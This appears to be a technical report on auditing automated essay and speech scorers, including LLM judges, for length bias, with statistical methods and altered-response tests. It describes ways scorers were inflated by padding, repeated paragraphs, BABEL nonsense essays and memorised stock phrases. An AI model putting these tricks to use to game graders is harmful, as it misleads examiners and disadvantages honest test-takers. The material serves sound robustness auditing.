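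In 11 of the 12, scores fell relative to human grades as essays got longer. With a single overall score, this drop from the shortest quarter of essays to the longest was 19 to 36% of the grading scale. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored the shortest quarter too high by 22% of the scale and the longest too low by 7%. The researchers warn that the students who write the most would be penalised the most.

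That is true relative to human grades, but it doesn't show that the models disliked long essays. A program that gave every essay the same score would show an even clearer decline, because human grades rise with length while its scores would stay flat. With a single overall score, these models came close to that, with average QWKs of 0.06 to 0.23. The best combination reached 0.39, which is lower than the QWK of a score based on length alone.

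Results from one of the methods support the crowding explanation. The method stretched the averages of the trait scores so that the weakest essay on each question got the lowest possible grade and the strongest got the highest. With this method, the drop for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 29% of the scale to 5%, and SmolLM2-1.7B scored essays of every length about 8% too low. Part of the improvement may come from grading the traits separately rather than from the stretching. Qwen2.5-3B gave most traits only 2 to 4 out of 10 and still scored essays of every length too low after the stretching.

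### Strictness and length in learners' essays

Kucia and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's length correlations with the human ones on three collections of essays:

| Collection | Human grades and length | Llama 3.1 70B scores and length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (holistic, school essays) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (analytic, learners of English) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (analytic, learners of English) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

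The first row is consistent with Rangel and Davalos, but on ELLIPSE the model's scores followed length more closely than the human graders' scores did. Random mistakes can't explain the difference, because they would have pulled the model's figure below 0.18. Either the model gave some credit for length, or it gave more weight than the human graders did to something that goes with length, such as a wider vocabulary.

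The correlation between length and score also varies far more across the collections for human graders than for the model. If a model's scores correlate moderately and fairly steadily with length, it will seem to give length too little weight where human graders reward it heavily and too much where they don't. Researchers who claim that LLMs are less sensitive to length than people therefore need to say which graders they are comparing them with.

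Kucia and colleagues conclude that strictness is a bigger problem than length. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored the ELLIPSE essays 1.04 points below the human grades for grammar and 1.05 points below for spelling and punctuation, on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of the weaker models gave scores more than 1.5 points too low. The strictness was so consistent that five ELLIPSE essays were usually enough to detect it.

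Errors from uniform strictness or leniency are larger than errors that depend on length, but they are easier to correct. If a scorer is one point too strict on every essay, adding a point to every score fixes the error, and the ranking of students stays correct throughout. An error that depends on length changes the ranking, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't fix it. A small average error can also hide a length problem. In the essays Rangel and Davalos used, Kimi-K2.6 scored only 0.01 points below the human graders on average, yet its scores were bunched in the middle like those of the other models.

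### A model that followed spoken word count

In speech scoring, by contrast, Qwen2.5-72B graded the Speak & Improve transcripts zero-shot. Its scores followed word count more closely than the human graders' scores did (0.733 against 0.659), though less closely than the trained text scorer's. Gao and colleagues describe this as "some verbosity bias". The result suggests that a model can rely on length without training on graded answers.

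Qwen's scores correlated with the human grades at 0.755. If they had differed from those grades only by random error, they would have correlated with word count at about 0.755 × 0.659, or 0.50. The actual correlation was higher than even the human figure of 0.659, so among learners with the same human grade, those who said more tended to get higher scores from Qwen.

But the same happened with the speech recogniser's confidence in its own transcript, which correlated with the human grades at 0.657 and with Qwen's scores at 0.719. Random mistakes would again have given about 0.50. Qwen saw only the words, so it can't have been rewarding the confidence figure itself. Clear speech probably produced transcripts with fewer errors, which read better. As with the trained scorers, random error in the human grades may also partly explain why Qwen's correlations were higher. These figures therefore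 don't prove that Qwen rewarded length for its own sake.

Qwen also had less information than the human examiners, who could hear pronunciation and hesitation. It had only the transcript, so it could judge only what the learner said and how much. A grader restricted to the transcript may follow word count more closely because it has fewer other signs of skill.

### Choosing between two chatbot replies

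Developers also use LLMs to judge which of two chatbot replies to the same question is better. Early studies found that these LLMs tended to prefer the longer reply, which is known as verbosity bias. Rangel and Davalos describe their essay results as the opposite of this bias, but the two kinds of study measure different things.

Studies of chatbot replies usually test whether the judge prefers the longer of two replies when the extra words add nothing. The essay studies compare the model with human graders who gave long essays much higher grades. Suppose 100 words of padding raise a model's score by 0.1 points and a human's grade by 0.3. The model has a verbosity bias, but it rewards length less than the human does. Crowded scores also can't affect a choice between two replies, because the judge doesn't rate them on a scale.

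Recent judges no longer all treat length the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired replies with padded versions of themselves and measured each judge's preference, with 0 meaning none and positive numbers favoring the longer version. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the shorter reply was instead missing some content, all five judges in the study chose the complete one 88 to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore tell useful length from filler, at least when comparing both versions side by side.

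*Reliability without Validity* (2026) appears to contradict this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges, including the same five models, on ordinary pairs of replies and correlated the difference in length with the judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge and 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude that verbosity bias is now small. However, longer replies in ordinary pairs are sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the correlation can hide a preference for padding. The padded pairs are better evidence because their content stays the same.

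The newest models tend to mark padding down. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They had a model pad one of the answers with redundant sentences and told every judge to ignore length. The table shows how much more or less often a judge chose an answer once it had been padded, in percentage points:

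| Judge | Clearer answer padded | Less clear answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | +13 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −11 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −10 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −18 | −1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −19 | −4 |

The changes in the last column are small for the newer judges partly because those judges seldom chose the less clear answer even without padding. Lukassen and colleagues count the reaction to padding on the clearer answer as a bias in all five of the 2026 models. That is debatable. The better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding can make it less clear, so a judge may be right to mark it down.

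An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a current LLM rewards padding because older LLM judges did. These results also don't show how the same model would grade a student's essay, where it has to choose a score on a scale without a shorter version to compare.

### Ignoring bulk or missing development

LLM scores on school essays are less strongly related to length than human scores are. The models may be ignoring padding that human graders wrongly reward, or they may be overlooking extra reasons and examples that human graders rightly credit.

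Kucia and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 70B kept more strictly than human raters to the rubric's content criteria and avoided their habit of confusing length with quality. Rangel and Davalos also think that models which give length less weight may score closer to what the rubric describes. Neither study checked whether the extra words in the long essays deserved credit.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that models from the GPT and Llama families tended to give short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than humans did. This gives some support to the unfavourable interpretation of the lower correlation between the models' scores and essay length. If those essays really lacked development, the models were overlooking a weakness, and the lower correlation is not a sign of better judgement.

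The largest disagreements in the study by Rangel and Davalos were on 36 essays, where at least two-thirds of the models were two or more points away from the human grade. The models scored 24 of these too low, and those 24 had a median length of 674 words, about twice that of the whole sample. Most of the 36 had a human grade of 5 or 6. The models may have missed what made the long essays good, but a scorer that rarely gives a grade above 4 would make the same errors even if it recognised their quality.

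Spelling and grammar mistakes may also explain low scores on long essays. Llama 3.1 70B graded both especially strictly in the ELLIPSE essays. Long essays usually contain more mistakes in total, so a model that penalizes the number of mistakes will mark them down even if it takes every argument into account.

The averages are inconclusive. Under either explanation, the model should tend to give the lower score to the longer of two essays with the same human grade. But the partial correlation between model score and length, holding the human grade fixed, is about +0.06 when calculated from the median figures, which is close to zero and, if anything, positive rather than negative. Random error in the human grades pushes this figure up, so it could hide a real difference in how models and humans treat length, but the published correlations don't show one.

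A more informative check would be for experienced graders to read the long essays that the models scored low and mark each passage that adds a reason, an example or a needed explanation. If most passages add something the rubric rewards, the models missed development. If most repeat earlier points, the original graders were too generous.

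## Checking scores against length with correlations and length-only baselines

To check a scorer for length dependence, an auditor needs each response's human grade, machine score and length. A spreadsheet can handle most of the calculations. ETS's free evaluation program, RSMTool, automates some of them for scorers built with it. Its command for evaluating an outside scorer lists no option for length, so anyone auditing a purchased scorer has to run the length checks separately. By default, RSMTool also excludes responses that humans graded 0. Many of these are likely to be very short, so the auditor should turn that setting off before running any length checks.

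### Choosing a length measure and plotting the scores

The auditor should choose the length measure before looking at any scores. Word count is the usual choice for essays. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a comparison of LLM judges with human raters, counts characters instead, so a response with long words counts as longer. Spoken answers need separate checks for word count and speaking time, because the two can give very different results.

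The auditor next plots the human grades and the machine scores against length on the same axes. Whole-number grades fall in rows, so the plot is easier to read if the responses are sorted by length and divided into about ten groups, with the average of each group plotted. If the averages climb steeply among short responses and level off among long ones, the logarithm of the word count will fit better than the count itself. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is an equal step, so going from 100 words to 200 counts the same as going from 300 to 600. A Spearman correlation doesn't need this adjustment, because taking logarithms leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

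### Comparing the correlations

The auditor then correlates length with the human grades and with the machine scores, using the same responses for both. Rangel and Davalos found a correlation of 0.73 between length and human grades for the school essays that LLMs graded zero-shot. The median model's scores correlated with length at 0.42 and with the human grades at 0.53.

Gao and colleagues state the usual criterion, which is that a shortcut is present when machine scores follow a feature much more closely than human grades do, but they set no threshold for "much". By this criterion, the LLMs had no length shortcut on the school essays, because their scores correlated with length at 0.42, well below the 0.73 for human grades. Gao and colleagues' text scorer for spoken English did have one, because its scores correlated with word count at 0.872, compared with 0.659 for human grades.

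### Calculating three partial correlations

These three correlations are enough to calculate the partial correlation between human grades and machine scores with length held fixed. For the school essays it is:

(0.53 − 0.73 × 0.42) ÷ √[(1 − 0.73²) × (1 − 0.42²)] = 0.223 ÷ 0.620 ≈ 0.36

Holding length fixed therefore lowers the correlation from 0.53 to 0.36. The same formula gives two more partial correlations if the auditor holds the human grade or the machine score fixed instead:

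| Partial correlation | LLMs on school essays | Text scorer on spoken answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human grade and machine score, length fixed | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Machine score and length, human grade fixed | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Human grade and length, machine score fixed | 0.64 | −0.01 |

Rangel and Davalos published the 0.36 and the 0.64, and the other figures follow from the published correlations. The first row shows that both kinds of scorer agree with humans to some extent even among responses of equal length. The second row shows that the text scorer gave much higher scores to speakers who said more than to others with the same human grade. The third row shows that when two school essays had the same LLM score, humans usually gave the longer one a higher grade. The humans were giving credit for something correlated with length that the LLMs weighted less, and it could be padding or real development.

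*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* treats its partial correlations as a robustness check, not a causal analysis. This is sensible because holding length fixed can also remove real differences in skill.

### Building a length-only baseline

A length-only baseline is a scorer whose only input is the length of the response. Its QWK against human grades shows how much agreement is possible from length alone.

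The simplest baseline needs no human grades. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* tests one that gives the shortest essay on each question the lowest grade, the longest the highest, and the others grades in between, in proportion to their length. This baseline reached an average QWK of 0.523, compared with 0.388 for the best small model it tested and 0.769 between two human raters. However, one extremely long essay pushes down the scores of all the others.

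Rangel and Davalos used a sturdier method that learns the human scale from a small set of graded essays:

1. Pick 100 graded essays at random and sort them by length.
2. Divide them so that each grade gets the same number of essays as the humans gave it. In a typical 100 of these essays, the 8 shortest would get a 1, the next 27 a 2, the next 37 a 3, the next 21 a 4, the next 6 a 5 and the longest a 6.
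3. Move the dividing lines one at a time to get the highest possible QWK on the 100 essays.
4. Use those lines to score the remaining essays, and calculate the QWK on them.
5. Repeat with other random sets of 100 and average the results. Rangel and Davalos did this 40 times.

They applied similar dividing lines to the LLM scores:

| Scorer | Graded essays used | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight LLM | 0 | 0.604 |
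| Best open-weight LLM, with dividing lines | 100 | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best LLMs, with dividing lines | 100 | 0.621 |
| Length alone | 100 | 0.688 |
| The three LLMs and length combined | 100 | 0.758 |

The length-only baseline had the advantage of learning how often humans give each grade, so the fair comparison is with LLMs that also used 100 graded essays. The baseline still beat them, and it reached 0.648 with only 25 graded essays.

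QWK measures agreement with the human grades, and these grades followed length closely, so the baseline's lead doesn't mean that counting words is a better way to judge writing. Rangel and Davalos call the baseline a validity check rather than a goal. Part of its lead also came from using the whole scale. It gave a 5 or 6 to 58% of the essays that humans had graded that high, while the best LLM without dividing lines did so for 9%.

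The last row of the table is more informative about the LLMs. Adding their scores to length raised the QWK from 0.688 to 0.758, so their scores reflected something that humans valued and length didn't capture. An auditor can run the same test on any scorer by fitting one model that predicts human grades from length alone and another that uses both length and the machine score. If the second model's predictions are hardly better, the scorer adds little to a word count.

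A scorer can beat the length-only baseline and still have a length problem. Gao and colleagues' text scorer predicted the human grades better than word count alone did (0.758 against 0.659), but it still used length as a shortcut. For a trained scorer, the auditor should fit the baseline to the same graded responses that the developers used for training, so that differences in training data don't affect the comparison.

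### Examining errors by fifths of length

To see how errors vary with length, the auditor sorts the responses by length, divides them into five equal groups and averages the machine score minus the human grade in each. If the questions have different scales, the auditor should first divide each error by the width of its scale, as did the study of small models, whose questions included one scored from 0 to 3 and another from 0 to 60.

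A scorer that is equally strict at every length has the same average error in all five groups. If the error falls from the shortest group to the longest, the scores rise less with length than the human grades do. The LLMs showed this pattern on school essays, where the median model's error fell from +0.52 to −0.78. If the error rises, the scorer gives more credit for length, or for something that goes with it, than the human graders did. Random mistakes by human graders largely cancel out in these averages, so the averages are easier to interpret than correlations.

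Even so, an average error near zero in every fifth of the responses by length doesn't rule out length bias in a trained scorer. Least squares keeps the training errors uncorrelated with length, so this pattern can appear even when the scorer gives too much credit for padding.

### Repeating the checks for each question

Essays need the same precaution as spoken answers, because mixing responses to different questions can hide a relation between length and score. It can also create a false one if one question gets both longer responses and higher grades.

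*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, checks whether scores are related to length. Across all 800 reports, the correlation between length and score was −0.02, which looks like no relation. Because the overall figure could hide a bias, the researchers also calculated a separate correlation for each of the 50 writing tasks. Each task had only 16 reports, and with so few, correlations between about −0.5 and 0.5 are common by chance alone, so the average of the separate correlations is more useful than any one of them.

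How an auditor groups the responses can reverse the conclusion. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, longer answers scored higher within each question, but the wordier AI model scored no better overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Length-only baselines also need to be fitted separately for each question. When Rangel and Davalos fitted theirs to six questions and tested it on the seventh, it reached an average QWK of 0.67 but only 0.49 on the question about car-free cities. That question had the longest essays (a median of 436 words), so a baseline fitted to shorter essays presumably scored many of them too high.

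### Adding confidence intervals

Every correlation and QWK in an audit needs a confidence interval. With 1,000 essays, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.37 to 0.47. With 100 essays it runs from about 0.24 to 0.57, which is too wide to settle most disputes about length.

Bootstrapping works for all of these statistics. The computer draws a new sample of the same size from the responses, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this at least 2,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. If each person gave several responses, the computer should draw people rather than responses, because responses from the same person tend to be similar.

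To compare two scorers, the auditor should calculate the difference between them in each resample and find its interval. When Rangel and Davalos compared GLM-5.2 with Gemma-4-31B this way, the interval for the difference in QWK was −0.007 to 0.061, which includes zero. The same method works for the gap between the human and machine correlations with length, or for the drop in a correlation when length is held fixed.

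### Why a trained scorer usually follows length more closely

The shortcut criterion has a weakness that Gao and colleagues don't discuss. A trained scorer normally follows length more closely than human grades do, as the earlier illustration with two features showed. The derivation below, which is original to this report, shows why the same rule holds for any least-squares scorer that can use length.

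Call the human grade H, the machine score M, the length L and the error e, so that H = M + e. In the training data, least squares leaves e uncorrelated with L. It also leaves e uncorrelated with M, because otherwise stretching or shrinking all the scores would have made the errors smaller. With SD for standard deviation, two equations follow:

r(H,L) × SD(H) = r(M,L) × SD(M)

r(H,M) × SD(H) = SD(M)

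The first holds because e contributes nothing to the relation between H and L, so all of that relation must come from M. The second holds because e contributes nothing to the relation between H and M. Dividing the first equation by the second gives:

r(M,L) = r(H,L) ÷ r(H,M)

No scorer agrees perfectly with human grades, so r(H,M) is below 1 and the formula gives a higher correlation with length for machine scores than for human grades. For Gao and colleagues' text scorer, the formula gives 0.87, close to the actual 0.872, which is why the partial correlation between human grades and word count was almost zero with this scorer's scores held fixed.

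An auditor can use the formula's result as a second benchmark alongside the human correlation. If the machine correlation is well above this benchmark, either the scorer gives length more weight than it needs to predict the grades, or the audited responses differ from the training ones. A correlation close to the benchmark is normal for a trained scorer but may still be harmful. The benchmark doesn't apply to zero-shot scorers, because they weren't fitted to the grades. For the LLMs on school essays, the formula gives 0.73 ÷ 0.53, or 1.38, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

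### Correcting for noise in human grades

Random error in the human grades can also explain part of the gap between human and machine correlations with length, because it weakens the human correlation. An automated scorer gives the same response the same or nearly the same score every time, so its correlation isn't weakened this way.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, define a response's true score as the average grade it would get from human graders in general. With H1 and H2 for the grades of two independent graders and T for the true score, the correction is:

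r(M,T) = r(M,H) ÷ √r(H1,H2)

On one writing question in an ETS test of English, two graders' scores correlated at 0.823. After correction for noise in the human grades, the machine scores correlated at 0.993 with the true scores, which implies an uncorrected correlation of about 0.90. Most of the apparent disagreement between the machine and the graders therefore came from that noise. The correction requires a second grade for only some of the responses, and here 568 of the 11,532 test-takers had one.

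The same correction applies to length, with r(H,L) in place of r(M,H). Suppose two graders of the Speak & Improve recordings would correlate at 0.80 (an invented figure). The human correlation with word count would then rise from 0.659 to 0.659 ÷ √0.80, or 0.74. Qwen2.5-72B, the LLM that graded the same transcripts zero-shot, correlated with word count at 0.733, so it would no longer exceed the human figure. The text scorer, at 0.872, still would. Noise in the human scores could explain that whole gap only if two graders correlated at about 0.57 or lower.

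The correction can change the sign of a result. For the school essays, the partial correlation between LLM scores and length was +0.06 with the human grade held fixed. If two graders correlate at 0.745, the published QWK for this collection, holding the true score fixed instead (the average grade human graders would give) changes the figure to about −0.24. If each grade combines two graders' judgements, the grades are less noisy and the figure is about −0.07. Either way, the LLMs seem to have scored longer essays somewhat lower than shorter ones with the same true score. These are rough estimates from median correlations, but they show why an auditor should get a second grade for part of the sample before interpreting a small partial correlation.

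This correction removes only random error. If all the graders reward padding, that bias remains in both their average and the true score. The formula can also produce a correlation above 1. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* takes this as a sign that the errors aren't random and advises reporting the value as 1.0.

### Misleading samples and targets

The correlation between score and length depends on how much the responses vary in length. If an auditor chose school essays with half the usual spread of lengths, the correlation for human scores would fall from 0.73 to about 0.47, even though the graders awarded the same number of points per word. Adding extra very short and very long essays would raise the correlation. The auditor should therefore draw the sample at random from the responses the scorer will actually grade, and report the points gained per 100 words as well as the correlation.

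A correlation can also miss a curved relation between length and score. Suppose a scorer gives an average of 2 to essays of 100 words, 4 to essays of 300 words and 2 to essays of 500 words. If there are equal numbers of each, the correlation is zero, even though average scores differ by two points between lengths. A rank correlation doesn't help, because the scores rise and then fall. The plot and the averages by fifths of length would show the pattern. A partial correlation has the same limitation, because it removes only the straight-line part of the relation with length.

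A correlation of zero with length is also the wrong target when good writers tend to write more. If human grades correlate with length at 0.73, a scorer whose scores are unrelated to length can't correlate with those grades above √(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.68. To reach zero, it would have to give long, well-developed essays lower scores than they deserve.

Gao and colleagues instead use the correlation between human scores and length as their reference point. This is a better target, provided the auditor first corrects it for noise and the people responsible for the test accept that the graders gave length the right amount of credit.

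## Testing a scorer with altered responses

An auditor can test how a surface feature affects scores by taking a real response, changing one thing about it, such as adding 100 words of padding, and scoring both versions. The two versions form a matched pair with the same writer, question and ideas, so if their scores differ by more than the scorer normally varies from run to run, the change caused the difference. Correlations between length and score can't establish this effect, because long essays differ from short ones in many ways and a partial correlation can control only for what someone has measured.

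The result applies only to the change the auditor made. A repeated paragraph, a stock phrase and a new reason may affect the score very differently, so an auditor needs several altered versions of each response.

### Making and scoring the pairs

1. Choose responses from every question and every part of the score scale, leaving out any that the developers used for training. Weak and strong answers may react differently, and an answer that already has the top score can't gain anything.
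2. Make the altered versions, changing one thing at a time. Ask someone who hasn't seen the scores to check that nothing else has changed.
3. Score every version separately with the same settings. Score an unchanged copy of each original again too, because an LLM may give the same text different scores on different runs.
4. In each pair, subtract the original's score from the altered version's score.
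5. Report the average change in points with its 95% confidence interval, for all the pairs together and for low-, middle- and high-scoring originals separately.

The number of pairs needed depends on how much the score changes vary from pair to pair. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.1 points for the average change, and 400 pairs give about 0.05.

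For a test whose makers have decided that extra words earn nothing by themselves, the auditor might use these changes:

| Change to the response | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole response or one paragraph | No gain |
| Add sentences that restate a point or the question | No gain |
| Add stock phrases | No gain |
| Cut sentences that only repeat earlier ones | No loss |
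| Reword it informally | No change, unless the rubric covers style |
| Add a relevant new reason or example | A gain |

The last change guards against a misleading pass. A scorer that gave every essay a 3 would pass all the other tests.

An auditor can test a speech scorer by adding or trimming silence before the first word or after the last. This changes the length of the recording but not the answer, so the score should stay the same. Silence added between words, however, makes the speaker sound hesitant and may justify a lower fluency score. Any added silence should be background noise copied from the same recording, since pure digital silence could itself affect an audio scorer. The auditor should then run the speech recogniser again, in case the edit has changed the transcript.

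### A worked example

Suppose an auditor adds 100 words of restatement to each of eight essays, and a scorer grades both versions from 1 to 6. The numbers are invented, and a real test would need many more pairs.

| Essay | Original | Padded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 2.6 | 2.9 | +0.3 |
| D | 3.1 | 3.5 | +0.4 |
| E | 3.6 | 3.8 | +0.2 |
| F | 4.2 | 4.3 | +0.1 |
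| G | 4.8 | 4.9 | +0.1 |
| H | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

The changes add up to 2.0, so the average is 0.25 points. Their standard deviation is 0.18. The 95% interval is:

average change ± t × standard deviation of the changes ÷ √(number of pairs)

The multiplier t is 2.36 for eight pairs and falls to about 2 for 30 or more. The margin is therefore 2.36 × 0.18 ÷ √8, or 0.15, and the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.40. If the test's makers had decided that adding 100 words of restatement should change a grade by no more than 0.1 points, this scorer would probably fail. The four weakest essays gained 0.4 points on average and the four strongest gained 0.1, so padding would help weak writers most.

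Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If eight other people had written the padded essays and received the same scores, the margin would have been about 1.4 points instead of 0.15, because most of the variation would have come from differences between writers.

Whole-number scores can hide a small effect. A rise from 3.1 to 3.4 disappears if the program rounds both to 3, so the auditor should ask the developer for unrounded scores. If there are none, the auditor should also report how many altered responses scored higher than, lower than or the same as their originals.

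### The ETS challenge to e-rater

In an early test of this kind, *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing experts to produce GRE essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. According to Wendler and Bridgeman's (2014) summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, the 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. They read a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for, and wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers then scored each essay without knowing what its writer had intended.

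The writers expected e-rater to score 30 of the essays too high, and they were right about 26. It scored eight of those at least two points above the readers' average on the six-point scale. Attempts to get a score that was too low worked less often, in 10 of 24 cases.

Repetition produced the largest gaps. Some writers repeated a set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph but reworded its first sentence, swapped a few key words and reordered the rest.

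This was hard to predict from e-rater's agreement with human readers on ordinary essays. In another ETS study from the same period, e-rater scored within one point of human readers on 93% of GRE essays. On the challenge essays, it did so on about 65%, while the two human readers scored within one point of each other on 92%.

The challenge compared e-rater's scores with human readers' scores, not with e-rater's scores for unaltered versions of the essays. It showed that e-rater could badly overrate an essay, but it couldn't measure how many points the repetition added. Some writers also combined tricks, such as pairing rambling or faulty logic with complex sentences and relevant vocabulary.

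ETS later added filters to e-rater for essays that repeat the same words heavily or share little vocabulary with the question. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in a summary also titled *Stumping e-rater*, say that later versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human graders without an e-rater score. A flag like this doesn't change how the scorer treats repetition, and a slightly different alteration may avoid the flag and still raise the score. An auditor should therefore record both the score of each altered response and whether the system flagged it.

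### Nonsense essays from the BABEL generator

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into a fluent-looking but meaningless essay. One essay, generated from "snow" and "holidays", contains the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes submitting the essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scored them. All 38 essays in his results got at least a 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Of those 16, all but two were 950 to 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman made the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs together. (Another essay got a 0 and a warning that it was too long to score accurately, according to Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator*.)

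The lengths of the top-scoring essays suggest that length helped, but they don't show how much. Scoring a single 500-word BABEL essay before and after mixing in a second one would measure the effect.

ETS researchers repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, gave many more 3s on three of the tasks. On a fourth task, which asks test-takers to compare two sources, the scores didn't change.

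Cahill and colleagues then built a detector from e-rater's own measurements, such as how rare the words were. It separated BABEL essays from genuine ones with no errors in their test. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged fewer than 100, almost all of which human graders had given a 1 or judged unscorable.

Perelman objects that the detector solves a problem nobody has, because students can't run the generator during an exam. But they can memorise long, rare words and inflate their essays, and he doubts that the detector would catch them. Cahill and colleagues accept that students are unlikely to write anything like a BABEL essay, and that a mixture of sense and nonsense would be harder to identify.

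A 2014 ETS experiment led by Isaac Bejar, which Cahill and colleagues also describe, tested something closer to what a student might do. The researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms and scored the essays again. Between 80 and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman replies that 5% is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. An auditor can settle this by replacing, for example, 5, 10, 20 and 40% of the words to find the point at which scores start to rise.

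### Stock phrases

Memorised phrases are a more realistic risk. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) gives an example of an essay opening that students can memorise. It begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge" and is 53 words long, with a blank for the topic. It would make up about a fifth of a 250-word essay.

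Bejar and colleagues used a program to look for stock phrases, or "shell language", in more than 200,000 GRE essays. They checked the program's results against the judgement of two scoring experts and had a selection of the essays graded again. They found no evidence that stock phrases had affected the original scores. The new scores were lower, but the researchers attribute this to lenient grading in general.

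That is reassuring about the GRE, but it is little evidence about e-rater by itself. Wendler and Bridgeman explain that human graders produced the GRE essay scores and that e-rater was used only to check them. To test a scorer directly, an auditor could find real essays that contain stock phrases, delete the phrases and score the essays again. This also avoids the awkward joins that come from inserting phrases.

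### Repetition and padding in recent scorers

Newer technology has not removed the weakness that ETS found in 2001. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, tested a scorer based on DeBERTa, a neural network pretrained on general text and then trained on graded essays. They found it highly susceptible to duplicated text. Copying the whole response raised its scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6, according to Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*

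Walsh and Ivan got the opposite result with their differently designed scorer, which grades short answers about difficult situations at work or college, such as two friends disagreeing over how to run a group project. An LLM checks each answer for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression trained on human grades converts the LLM's output into a score from 1 to 5. The test measures skills like teamwork, so spelling and style are construct-irrelevant.

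They took 545 responses to 30 questions, choosing up to two from each tenth of the score range for each question, and made four longer versions of each one. The intervals below are approximate, because they are converted to points from the published effect sizes:

| Version | Average words | Average score | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 | | |
| Whole response repeated | 107 | 2.82 | −0.29 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
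| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.02 | −0.12 to +0.08 |
| Summary of the situation | 96 | 3.12 | +0.01 | −0.09 to +0.10 |
| Stock sentence | 66 | 3.28 | +0.17 | +0.09 to +0.26 |

The summary of the situation made responses 77% longer but did not raise scores. The stock sentence, a promise to handle the situation respectfully and without judging anyone, added only 12 words and raised scores by an average of 0.17 points. Whether that gain is a fault is debatable, because the sentence describes a relevant behaviour but anyone could memorise it. The spread of the scores also shrank, from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than the average.

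Walsh and Ivan also paired responses with the wrong question. The average score fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, so the scorer does respond to content. When the new question tested the same skill, the average was still 2.38, and only 13% of responses got the minimum score of 1. A memorised answer about collaboration might therefore earn some credit on any collaboration question.

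Spelling mistakes barely lowered scores until the text was almost unreadable. The average score fell by only 0.13 points when 30% of the characters were changed at random, but by 0.87 points at 40%. When an LLM rewrote the answers at about a third-grade reading level, the average fell by 0.22 points. Those versions were also about 12 words shorter than the originals, so the drop may have come from lost detail rather than simpler wording.

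Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, suggest that LLM-based scoring could overcome the tendency of older systems to reward length. Their results are consistent with this, but the scorer's design may matter more than its use of an LLM, because repeating an answer adds no new behaviours for the scorer to detect. A model asked for a single overall grade might score repeated answers differently.

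### Informal wording

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as graders. They wrote a formal answer to each of 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. The models gave every answer an overall score from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalize grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

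Informal wording still lowered an essay's score by an average of 1.90 points when Llama graded it and 1.20 when Qwen did. Grammar errors lowered it by 0.60 and 0.30, and the effect of non-native phrasing was in between. The same changes made little difference to scores in mathematics and programming, where a model can check whether an answer is correct.

The sample was only 20 essays, but the penalty was very consistent. Llama's average penalty was 1.90 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.1, calculated from the published effect size. Because the scores were whole numbers, the published figures also imply that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points.

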